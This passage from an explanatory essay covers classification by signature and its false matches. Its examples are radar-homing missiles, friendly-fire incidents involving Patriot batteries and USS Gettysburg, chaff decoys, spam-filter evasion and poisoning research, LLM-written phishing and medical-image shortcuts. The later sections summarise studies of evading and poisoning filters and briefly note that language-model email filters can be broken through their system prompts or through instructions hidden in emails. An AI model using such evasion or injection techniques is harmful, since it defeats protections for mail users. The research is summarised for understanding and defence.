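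Keeping their radars off also hurt the Serbs, because the radars could do less to protect the country. Lambeth credits his colleague John Stillion with the explanation that they could accept this because NATO was finding and destroying few of the Serb army's tanks and troops. If NATO had been killing soldiers in large numbers, the army's leaders would have demanded a more active air defence. More radars would then have come on, and NATO would probably have destroyed more batteries and lost more aircraft.

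In May 2025, India and Pakistan sent drones across their border. India said it had neutralised an air defence system at Lahore but did not name the weapon. Pakistan said India was using Harops (The War Zone, *Israeli-Made Harop Attack Drones Launched By India By The Dozens, Pakistan Claims*). Harop, a relative of Harpy, has a camera and an operator as well as a radar-seeking sensor. Other reports mentioned Harpy itself, but SSPC (2025) notes that official sources had not confirmed which systems either side used.

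Few of the drones seem to have hit radars. In *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Usman Haider found only one public example of an Indian drone getting through and causing damage. India claimed to have destroyed radars at three other sites, but no commercially available satellite images confirmed it. Haider expects both countries to turn to long-range anti-radiation missiles, because even old anti-aircraft guns can shoot down drones.

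The evidence is thin and comes mostly from the two governments. It is also of little use for judging how well radar-seeking works, because a drone that guns or jammers bring down on the way has no chance to match a signal. Satellite images would not show whether Pakistani crews switched off their radars when the drones approached, so the record may omit a successful suppression, as a count of wrecked batteries did in 1999.

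### Decoys on both sides

A crew that wants to keep its radar on can try to spoof the missile with a decoy emitter, a transmitter that imitates the radar's frequency and pulses so that the missile homes on it instead. The US Air Force has used decoy emitters to protect its TPS-75 mobile surveillance radar. A passive seeker measures only the signal, so the decoy must match the radar's signal as it changes but need not look like a radar. Each missile the decoy attracts may destroy it. A missile that also has its own radar or a camera is harder to fool, because the decoy must then resemble the target in some other way too.

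Attackers use decoys to get silent radars to transmit, since a crew that believes aircraft are approaching may switch on its radar and reveal its position. In 1999, Carlson described plans for a cheap air-launched decoy that would look like a fighter on enemy radar and draw missiles away from real aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Sal Collura, whose unit flew the F-16CJ, told Tirpak that his pilots could provoke a crew into turning on its radar by transmitting on certain frequencies or just by showing up. They could also blind the long-range search radars, so that individual batteries had to use their own radars.

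US aircraft over Yugoslavia also used 1,479 towed decoys, which trail behind an aircraft on a cable and give a radar-guided missile already in flight something else to follow. American specialists reportedly put false targets directly into Serb air defence computers as well, choosing ones that matched what the operators expected to see.

### The Patriot near Najaf

On 24 March 2003, four days after the invasion of Iraq began, a US F-16 flying about 30 miles south of Najaf fired a HARM at a ground radar that had locked on to it. The missile hit the radar, which belonged to a US Army Patriot battery, as US Central Command confirmed the next day in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt because the radar stood some distance from the main battery, an official said in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003).

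The US Air Force said the pilot had not known the radar was a Patriot's, according to the military newsletter Trench Art. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon head of weapons testing, suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the pilot may have mistaken it for an Iraqi radar. Pilots already had reason to fear Patriots, since a battery had misidentified a British aircraft and shot it down the day before, killing both crew members.

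The HARM worked as designed, homing on a real radar that was operating at the right frequency and tracking the aircraft. But it was a friendly Patriot radar, which makes it a collateral match if the intended target is an enemy radar. Another F-16 pilot saw it differently, saying that Patriots had regularly been locking on to American aircraft and that one fewer could now do so. If the aim was to stop radars from threatening aircraft, the missile achieved it.

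Aircraft partly solve this problem with identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft answers with a code. A passive missile seeker sends no query, so a friendly radar has nothing to answer. Near Najaf, reliably identifying the radar type would have been enough, because only the coalition had Patriots there. That would not work in a war where both sides use the same equipment. Hungary, for example, had SA-6 batteries of its own when it joined NATO in March 1999, 12 days before the alliance began bombing Yugoslavia.

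### What a radar signal leaves out

A signal can show a radar's type and direction, but not what stands next to the antenna. It also doesn't show who owns the radar, so crews need to know where friendly batteries are. Parsch says that the Serbs placed radars near places such as schools and hospitals, and that this often kept NATO from using HARMs, because a missile that lost the signal could hit the wrong building. The attackers needed a map and a missile that would stay close to the target after the radar stopped transmitting. A better signal library would not have helped, since the radar had been identified correctly.

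Civilian use is hardest to judge for long-range search radars. Air traffic controllers and air forces both need to track distant aircraft, and in the United States they share some radars. A target profile limited to fire-control radars would avoid most radars that controllers use, but it would also exclude the early-warning radars that help missile crews prepare. NATO fired 125 HARMs at early-warning radars in 1999, so that restriction would have been a real military disadvantage. Even a correct match to a military type would not show whether controllers were also using the radar to keep airliners apart, and the signal alone does not satisfy the legal duty to verify a target.

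Some limits on these weapons are political. General John Jumper, who commanded the US Air Force in Europe, said that the early-warning radars causing NATO the most trouble were in Montenegro, which was then part of Yugoslavia but whose government had distanced itself from the war. NATO's political leaders never approved attacks on those radars, and the Serbs usually knew when raids were coming. A HARM could have homed on them as readily as on any other radars, so the restriction had to come from the people who decided where to fire it.

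## Air defences and anti-ship missiles that match by echo and flight path

An air-defence radar works from echoes, so it can find aircraft and missiles that transmit nothing, whereas a HARM can find only a radar that is transmitting. An echo's delay gives the object's distance, the direction of the beam gives its bearing and height, and a series of echoes gives its speed and course. Because none of this shows whose aircraft it is, air defences compare the flight path with the way hostile aircraft and missiles fly, and use a radio query to identify friendly aircraft.

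The Patriot is an American ground-based air defence system. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), its computers calculate each object's height, speed and trajectory, classify it as a friendly aircraft, a hostile aircraft or some type of missile, and show the result as an icon on a screen in the control station. The crew therefore works largely from the computer's classification.

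A ballistic missile is easy to identify by its flight path because it falls from a great height at several times the speed of sound, which no airliner does. Other weapons are harder to tell from aircraft, particularly from one returning to land, because it descends towards a place that the battery may be defending, much as an attacking missile would.

### What a missing reply shows

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is supposed to settle such cases by sending a radio query, which a transponder on the aircraft answers. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the official British summary of a friendly-fire case, lists five modes of IFF. In Iraq in 2003, all coalition aircraft used Mode 1, which is unencrypted. An enemy could copy an unencrypted code, so a correct reply in Mode 4, which is encrypted, is better evidence that an aircraft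 is friendly.

The absence of a reply is much weaker evidence, because several causes give the operator the same reading. The target may be an enemy missile, a friend with a broken transponder, or an airliner that carries no military codes. The operator's own equipment may also have failed, or nobody may have loaded the right codes into it.

How much silence should count depends on how often friends fail to reply. Suppose that one radar track in 1,000 is an enemy missile, that all the others are friendly aircraft, and that missiles never reply:

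| Friends that do not reply | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance that a silent track is a missile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 50 | 50 | 5% |
| 1 in 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| All of them | 1 | 0.1% |

In the last row, the battery's own query equipment has failed. The lack of a reply then carries no information, but a crew unaware of the fault will still treat it as a warning.

The flight path also provides evidence. Suppose one friend in 50 fails to reply, and the silent track follows a path ten times as common among missiles as among friends. The chance that it is a missile then rises from 5% to about 33%, assuming that friends with broken transponders fly like other friends. By the cutoff rule for acting on a match, the crew should fire if a miss would be more than twice as bad as a false match. A crew that believes a missile is about to hit its own radar may well judge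 a miss to be that bad, and could then follow a sensible rule and still fire on a friend about two times in three.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent and was at about 17,900 feet. A US Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its system misidentified ZG710 as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The battery sent an identification query to the aircraft and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and it fired. The Patriot missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

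The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had complied with its rules of engagement. The computer had also applied its profile correctly. The Patriot identifies hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

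A narrower profile usually means more missed threats. Here narrowing it would have added little risk, because the criteria could have left out weapons that Iraq did not have. This would have caused misses only if the intelligence about Iraq's weapons was wrong. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's comparison of this case with a later one, goes further and says that nobody saw a threat from anti-radiation missiles in the region. If there were none, every match to this part of the profile was bound to be false, however accurately the radar measured the flight path.

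The board counted the criteria as one of eight contributory factors and did not rank them. It gave these as the other seven:

- *Rules of engagement*: they were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing in self-defence at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.
- *Firing doctrine and training*: the US Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Training concentrated on generic threats instead of those specific to Iraq, and on recognising threats instead of false alarms.
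- *Autonomous operation*: the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so it saw less of what was happening in the air around it.
- *The Patriot's IFF procedures*: the battery could send Mode 4 queries, but it had not loaded the Mode 1 codes.
- *The Tornado's IFF*: it had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and the aircrew did not know.
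- *Routing and airspace control*: the Tornado followed the published procedure for returning to base, but whoever wrote the procedure had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were and how far they could reach.
- *Orders and instructions*: the guidance for aircrew on flying without IFF was misleading.

Any one of several changes might have saved the aircraft. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. Waiting would probably have prevented the launch too, because the system would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A flight path gives more information the longer a radar follows it, but a doctrine of early engagement gives up that information to allow more time to intercept a real missile.

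It is less clear whether the missing Mode 1 codes contributed to the accident. The board said their absence made it more likely, but also found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any IFF query during the mission. A power failure could have disabled both modes.

The aircraft had passed its IFF check on the ground, and a British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft logged no fault. The navigator checked the switches at the proper times. Crews had a procedure for a failed IFF, but they could use it only if they knew about the failure, and the cockpit did not necessarily warn them when the power failed. The head of RAF Strike Command therefore recommended a warning for every kind of failure, and a query and reply between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off. With that check, fewer friendly aircraft would set off with a broken transponder, so a later failure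 to reply would be stronger evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

### A wider problem with the Patriot

About ten days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in January 2005. MIT Technology Review reports that the panel found IFF had "performed very poorly" and that batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking friendly aircraft. The panel also said that the system operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks, and that operators had learned to trust the software.

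The panel still judged the Patriot a "substantial success" and credited it with destroying eight or nine Iraqi missiles. Since it also shot down two friendly aircraft, about four in five of the objects it destroyed were real targets. That figure is poor for a weapon that can kill its own side's aircrew, though it would be good for many other detectors. The figure also combines ballistic missiles, which are fairly easy to recognise, with the anti-radiation missiles that the Tornado resembled.

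Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of the Patriot, suggested another cause. The United States and its allies had deployed 62 batteries, some of them close together, and one battery's radar might have picked up another's signals, generated a false target and attached it to a real aircraft nearby. He also argued that two of the interceptors had made large course corrections to reach aircraft that were not where the supposed missiles should have been. If he is right, tighter criteria might not have been enough, because the system would have been applying them to a false flight path. But the British board, which had the Tornado's data recorder, said that the aircraft's actual flight profile met the criteria, so for that aircraft overly broad criteria are the better-supported explanation.

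### USS Gettysburg and the returning jets

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18F jets preparing to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The first missile hit one jet just after its crew ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that the cruiser also tracked another friendly jet on radar but did not fire.

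The Gettysburg's crew had better reason to expect missiles than the Patriot crew in Kuwait. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, had spent several hours firing drones and cruise missiles at the carrier's group after its first strike on them. The flight paths were also ambiguous. Shukla writes that the first jet was passing through 2,000 feet at 300 knots, about 560 km/h, with its equipment set for landing. The ship detected two incoming tracks at 23:23 GMT, fired at the first a minute later and fired at the second about 40 seconds after that.

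In December 2025 the US Navy released its investigation with many passages blacked out. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes faults in several systems that should have shown the jets were friendly. The ship's IFF failed intermittently, sometimes showing old data and sometimes not displaying replies in Mode 5, the current encrypted mode. Link 16, a data network on which aircraft report their position and identity, had also dropped out repeatedly. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead also had radar trouble. According to Shukla, the cruiser's log recorded an average of 11 Mode 5 failures a day in the week before, when there should have been none.

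A Navy officer said that the software fault behind some of the Gettysburg's IFF trouble ran "across the board" on ships with the Aegis combat system, which combines a ship's radar, computers and weapons. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) says that no mechanical failure contributed to the shooting, but it also lists the IFF and radar malfunctions among the causes.

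The investigators were harder on the crew and its commanders. They judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. They found that people across the carrier's group had enough information and time to prevent it but did not intervene forcefully. Marine Corps Times reports that observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that somebody had labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". The officer on watch for the strike group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The investigation also found that the group's admiral should have stopped the second shot.

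Some of the mistakes came earlier. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It was in charge of the group's air defence but took no part in planning that night's strike. Shukla adds that its crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, without the plan for the defending fighters or the zones in which fighters and ships would share the defence. The crew knew too little about which aircraft would return, and when, to make up for an unreliable IFF.

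The people on watch did not know that IFF was failing, and Marine Corps Times quotes the investigation on their "expectation and false belief" that it and Link 16 were working. If both systems had worked, they could reasonably have expected a friendly jet to answer. Because IFF kept failing, a missing reply was much weaker evidence that a jet was hostile. IFF failed and was reset five times in the last five hours, and nobody reported this up the chain of command. Reporting it would not have repaired the system, but the captain would have known how little to infer from a missing reply.

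Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explained the firing rule in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, months before the official release. He wrote that ships under attack must engage anything "not positively identified as friendly", and that the Gettysburg's missile system would not fire at an aircraft that gave a correct Mode 5 reply. Such a rule protects friendly aircraft only while their replies get through. Shukla argues that the strike group's practice of letting subordinates act unless a superior objects suits a force whose systems all work, and that known faults called for tighter control.

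Eyer also believed that one operator had received a correct reply from the jet earlier. The ship then shut down part of its radar for the helicopter. When the ship detected the jet again, an operator identified it as a hostile missile. If so, the earlier reply didn't help because it was attached to a radar track that the ship had lost. Eyer relied on people who knew parts of the story, and the public version of the investigation is too heavily redacted to confirm every detail.

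He also warned that the Navy tends to blame a single captain and leave wider problems alone. The investigation puts most of the blame on the captain but also criticises people well beyond the ship. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and its lack of proficiency. Either a working IFF or a captain who made better use of the other evidence would probably have prevented the shot.

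Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March 2026, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, but the cause has not been established. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced an investigation, which was still open in September according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* (Valduga, 2026).

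### Chaff and the Atlantic Conveyor

Anti-ship missiles can also pick their targets by radar echo. The launching aircraft or ship gives the missile a rough position for the target, which may move during the missile's flight. As the missile gets close, it switches on a small radar in its nose, searches the area ahead and steers towards an echo that resembles a ship's. A simple seeker measures little more than the echo's strength and position, and a large merchant ship can match a warship on both.

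Warships exploit this weakness by spoofing missiles with *chaff*, clouds of thin strips that reflect radar. A cloud can give an echo as strong as a ship's, so the missile may follow the decoy instead of the ship. But the cloud contains nothing solid enough to set off the warhead or stop the missile, which can fly through and, if its radar is still searching, find another target.

Something like this may have happened to the Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship supporting the British force in the Falklands War. Argentine missiles hit the ship in May 1982, and it later sank. In a written answer in Hansard (1983), the defence minister Peter Blaker said that Argentina had fired the missiles at the carrier battle group, which included HMS Hermes and HMS Invincible. The ships took standard protective measures, including firing chaff. He said the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" and instead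 locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor, which was at the outer limit of the area they were searching.

Blaker was answering Tam Dalyell, a member of parliament, who had asked whether Rear Admiral Reffell had ministerial authority to tell journalists in New York that missiles aimed at Hermes were deflected and hit the Atlantic Conveyor. Blaker replied that the admiral did not need authority to speak to the press, but neither confirmed nor denied the account. He did not identify any one ship as the target or say that the chaff had caused the missiles to miss the warships. It therefore remains disputed whether the missiles were heading for Hermes, and whether the chaff diverted them or they failed to find a warship for some other reason.

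If the chaff did divert the missiles, it protected the warships but moved the harm to another ship. For the Argentine side, the carriers had evaded the missiles, and if the intended target was a carrier, the merchant ship was an unintended match. The British might still reasonably have accepted a greater risk to a supply ship to save a carrier and its aircraft, and without chaff the missiles might have hit either.

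A missile diverted by chaff can still lock on to another ship's echo, whereas shooting it down protects the whole group. A commander who relies on chaff therefore has to consider which ships lie beyond the cloud and whether they can hide their own echoes.

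## Spam filters and other classifiers trained on examples

Most mail filters learn their signature from examples. Spam varies too much and changes too quickly for people to write the criteria by hand, as they could for the Patriot because they knew how anti-radiation missiles fly. Instead, people label past messages as spam or legitimate, and software called a *classifier* measures which features separate the two groups. The labelled messages are its training data. Designers still choose what the classifier can measure, such as words, links or the sender's address, but the data determine how much each feature counts.

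### How a filter learns from labelled mail

The classic method is *naive Bayes*. The filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then divides one share by the other. A word that appears in 2% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate messages has a likelihood ratio of 20. To score a message, the filter starts with the odds that any message is spam and multiplies them by the ratio for each word. Programmers usually add logarithms instead, which ranks messages in the same order:

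> log-odds of spam = log(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + sum over words of log(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate))

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1. A message contains three words that are 20, 5 and 10 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. The filter multiplies these ratios and puts the odds at 1,000 to 1. The spammer then adds ten words that are half as common in spam as in legitimate mail, which divides the odds by 1,024 and leaves them about even. If the filter blocks only messages with odds above 100 to 1, four of those words are enough to get the message through. The sales pitch hasn't changed, and a human reader would still recognise it at once.

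The method is "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of each other within spam and within legitimate mail. But "credit" and "card" often appear together, so the filter counts much the same evidence twice and its odds are too extreme. It can still work well, because blocking depends only on whether a message scores above the threshold. A word that has appeared only once, in a spam message, would have an infinite ratio, so programmers pull the ratios of rare words towards the neutral value of 1.

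### Spammers who add innocent words

By the early 2000s, spammers were padding their messages with words typical of legitimate mail. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled this as a game between a spammer and a filter. Their simulated spammer earned 20 points for each spam message that got through and lost one point for each added word, so adding up to 20 words was worthwhile. They used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones. The filter missed all 481 spam messages when the spammer added words, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms.

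Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounted for the spammer's changes. For each incoming message, it identified the original spam messages that the spammer would have changed into that exact text, and counted their probabilities as evidence of spam. The filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones when the spammer added words, and missed 164 and blocked one legitimate message when the spammer substituted synonyms.

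The improved filter avoided blocking legitimate mail partly by assuming that spammers would always disguise obvious spam. It therefore treated a message that looked openly like spam as probably innocent, so it would let through obvious spam from someone who had not bothered to disguise it. The model also assumes that the spammer knows everything about the original filter and nothing about the improved one.

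When the researchers let the spammers and the filter continue adapting to each other, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Spammers overused certain words typical of legitimate mail until retraining led the filter to treat those words as signs of spam. The spammers then stopped using them, and the filter came to treat them as signs of legitimate mail again.

In 2005, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much a spammer needs to know. They trained two filters, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label. Both methods add up word weights, but maximum entropy chooses the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The table gives the approximate number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through.

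| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common English words, from the best list tried | 898 | 845 |
| Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam, from the best list tried | 112 | 149 |
| Words found with 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Words found with 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers had already used them. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than the other filter at the same false-positive rate, so a test on ordinary mail would have favoured it. But it was easier to attack, because it gave a few words very large weights, and a spammer who could find those words needed fewer of them.

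Frequent retraining was the only defence that worked for Lowd and Meek. Their attacks made the two filters block between 63% and 99.9% less spam. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much as before the attack. The simulated spammer did not look for new words after the retraining, so the experiment shows only that a filter can recover from a known list of words. Lowd and Meek could only "assume (and hope!)" that filters would retrain faster than spammers could find new ones.

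A filter trained on one person's mail can also rely on words that outsiders would struggle to guess, such as a colleague's nickname. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposal to treat common words as neutral and rely only on these private ones. Some private details are now easy to find. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* used web searches to collect information about 7,700 participants and automatically generated an email for each. Phishing messages try to trick the reader into giving away passwords or money, and personalising them almost tripled the share of people who clicked. The experiment tested people, not filters, but the same details could also make a message resemble the legitimate mail a personal filter was trained on.

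### Corrupting the training data

Retraining gives an attacker another opening, since the filter learns from mail the attacker sends. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested this on SpamBayes, a popular free filter that sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. The recipient correctly labels them as spam, and at the next retraining the filter learns that ordinary words indicate spam. It then starts to block legitimate mail, until the user turns the filter off.

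In one experiment, researchers started with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, and added attack messages that made up 1% of the total. When each attack message contained 90,000 words taken from internet discussion groups, the trained filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. At 2% of the training set, the attack messages contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages together, so someone looking for unusually long messages could probably have found them.

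In a subtler attack, the attacker tries to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam that contains the competitor's name and other words likely to appear in the bid. Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 legitimate messages, using 300 attack messages and a training set of 5,000. An attacker who guessed only 30% of a message's words could change the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

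Both attacks are a form of spoofing, but the attacker changes the profile, not the innocent mail, so the sender of that mail cannot notice or prevent the attack.

Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. One trained a small filter with and without each new message, and rejected the message if training on it caused many more mistakes on legitimate mail. This defence caught every message stuffed with dictionary words and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the attack on a single bid, because tests on past mail cannot reveal damage that appears only when the bid arrives.

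The other defence reset the thresholds after each retraining, because the attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. The filter then stopped classifying legitimate messages as spam, but it put almost all the spam in the unsure category.

### Mail written and filtered by language models

Early spammers had to replace or add words one at a time. A language model can rewrite a whole message in seconds, and many attackers now use one. Columbia Engineering's 2025 study with the security company Barracuda estimated that AI produces over half of spam. The estimate is based on the style of malicious mail that Barracuda had caught, so it leaves out anything its filters missed. The lead author said that attackers mainly used AI to remove typos and grammatical errors, and had not changed their strategies. Bad spelling is therefore becoming a weaker signature, although attackers still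 ask for money or a password.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested ten phishing detectors, five from academic research and five from industry, without retraining them. They scored each on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Nine of the ten did worse on messages written by language models than on messages written by people. The detector that did best on human-written messages scored 0.78 on those and 0.53 on the model-written ones. The two sets of messages came from different sources, so the drop may partly reflect other differences between them.

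In one controlled comparison, researchers rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages in three ways, and the detectors' results changed significantly with the method of rewriting. Results also changed in a second comparison, which kept the prompts the same and varied only the language model. On messages written by DeepSeek's model, one detector caught 7.4% and another caught 87.8%. Both had an overall score of about 0.20, which implies that the second also flagged a lot of legitimate mail.

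The language models made phishing messages more persuasive, but they often made legitimate messages even more persuasive. Flattery and appeals to authority helped distinguish human-written phishing from ordinary mail. Most of that difference disappeared in the model-written messages, so the likelihood ratio of a persuasive phrase moved towards 1. Legitimate senders can therefore weaken a filter's signature just by using the same writing tools as spammers.

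*Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) found that simple rewording reduced detection by filters built on language models as well as by older ones, although a language model might be expected to judge the request rather than its wording. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, had more encouraging results with a newer model. They tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 2.5, an older open model, on 3,300 real emails and six rewritten versions of each, 23,100 in all. When the models saw only the subject and body, Gemini passed 33 phishing messages as legitimate, compared with 1,190 for Qwen. But Gemini also labelled 398 legitimate messages as phishing, compared with 29 for Qwen, so part of its advantage came from being stricter.

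Both models recognised less than 30% of ordinary spam. Understanding the text better may not fix this, because whether a promotion or a conference invitation is spam depends on what the recipient wants, which the text doesn't show. A filter trained on one person's choices has information about what that person wants that a general model lacks.

Adding the sender, links and attachment names reduced Gemini's missed phishing messages from 33 to 13 and its false phishing alarms from 398 to 215. The improvement may be smaller on real mail because the researchers used a language model to fill in missing links and other details. Phishing messages could use only invented or look-alike domains, while spam and legitimate messages could use real ones. This rule is realistic for many attacks, but it also made the domain a reliable clue in the test.

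A filter built on a language model also depends on the instructions its operator writes. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that email agents built on such models could fail on more than 97% of phishing messages when researchers searched for instructions that caused failures. In controlled simulations, people fall for roughly 9% to 20% of messages. The 97% is a worst case, but it shows that an operator can ruin a capable filter without retraining it. An attacker may also try to influence the filter by hiding instructions in the email it reads.

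### Innocent mail that fits the profile

Some collateral matches happen because a filter looks for strings of letters instead of whole words. The name of the English town of Scunthorpe contains a vulgar word, and "specialist" contains the name of the impotence drug Cialis. A crude filter may therefore block a letter from the town council or an advertisement for a medical job. Splitting the text into whole words prevents this but makes evasion easier. Lowd and Meek mention spammers who wrote "vi@gra" once filters had learned the usual spelling.

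Legitimate senders can also be blocked because of other people's spam. Blocklist operators record the internet addresses that send spam, and they may list a whole range because a spammer can easily get around a block on a single address by moving to another. A small firm that rents a server in that range, or sends newsletters through the same service as a spammer, then has its mail blocked regardless of what it writes.

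Mislabelled examples can teach a filter to flag legitimate email. Toth and colleagues investigated an email from a public phishing collection because Gemini classed all seven versions of it as legitimate when given the sender and links. The email was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. A filter trained on that collection would have learned to treat such an email as phishing, and a test on the same collection would have counted this as a success. Lowd and Meek accepted a false-positive rate of 10% in their experiments partly because Hotmail users had mislabelled messages or disagreed about what spam was.

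### Checking who sent the message

Mail providers can avoid some of these problems by checking who sent a message as well as what it looks like. Email was designed without such a check, so anyone could put a bank's address in the "From" line. Three standards now let the receiving server verify the sender's *domain*, the part of the address after the @ sign:

- *SPF* (Sender Policy Framework): the domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
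- *DKIM* (DomainKeys Identified Mail): the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that covers the text and some of the headers. The receiving server checks it with a key that the domain's owner has published.
- *DMARC* (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance): the domain in the visible "From" line must match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. The owner also publishes a policy asking receivers to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

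DMARC is necessary because SPF checks a return address that readers usually don't see. Without DMARC, a spammer could pass SPF with their own domain while showing the reader a bank's domain. With SPF, DKIM and DMARC in place, copying the bank's wording and logo isn't enough to let a spammer use its exact domain.

Spammers can authenticate their mail too. Anyone can register a domain, list its servers and sign its mail, and the domain name can closely resemble a bank's. An attacker may also take over a real account, whose messages then pass every check. Authentication resembles encrypted IFF, except that an air force gives its codes only to friendly aircraft, while any domain owner can create valid credentials. A pass therefore confirms the domain but not the sender's intentions.

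Knowing the domain is still useful because a provider can track its reputation. A firm that shares a server with a spammer can build a good record for its own domain, and a spammer who ruins one domain's reputation has to start again with another. New domains have no record, so a provider that distrusts them will catch some spammers and inconvenience some honest new businesses.

A failed check is ambiguous because genuine mail can fail too, much as a friendly aircraft can fail to send an IFF reply. An automatically forwarded message arrives from a server that isn't on the original domain's list, so it can fail SPF. A mailing list that adds a footer changes the signed text, which can break the DKIM signature. A domain policy of rejecting every failure will therefore block some genuine mail along with the forgeries.

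### Shortcuts in medical images

People can read the words that a naive Bayes filter weighs, but a deep neural network for images builds its own features from the pixels, and its designers may not know which ones it uses. The result can be *shortcut learning*, where a classifier relies on a rule that works on its test data but fails when conditions change.

Classifiers trained on hospital data could learn many shortcuts. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018) assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test whether networks trained at some would work at others. Performance varied substantially between hospital systems, according to a summary in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*.

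A made-up example shows how a network could score well without using any information about the lungs. Suppose a training set has 10,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals, and 30% of the patients at one have pneumonia, compared with 1% at the other. A network that recognises the first hospital's images and labels them all "pneumonia" catches 97% of the cases, with a false-positive rate of 41%. The area under its ROC curve is 0.78. Within either hospital, the same rule gives every patient the same answer, and the area falls to 0.5.

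*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes an attempt to remove clues other than signs of disease from X-rays used to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia. Earlier data mixed children with adults, so a network could use age instead of signs of disease. Some images also came from low-resolution PDF files. The researchers removed these differences and cropped the images to the lungs, but the networks could still use traces of where each image came from. The researchers suggested that sicker patients may have been X-rayed lying down, or that a hospital may have used one machine only for its COVID-19 ward. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed that even an image's contrast and sharpness can serve as a shortcut.

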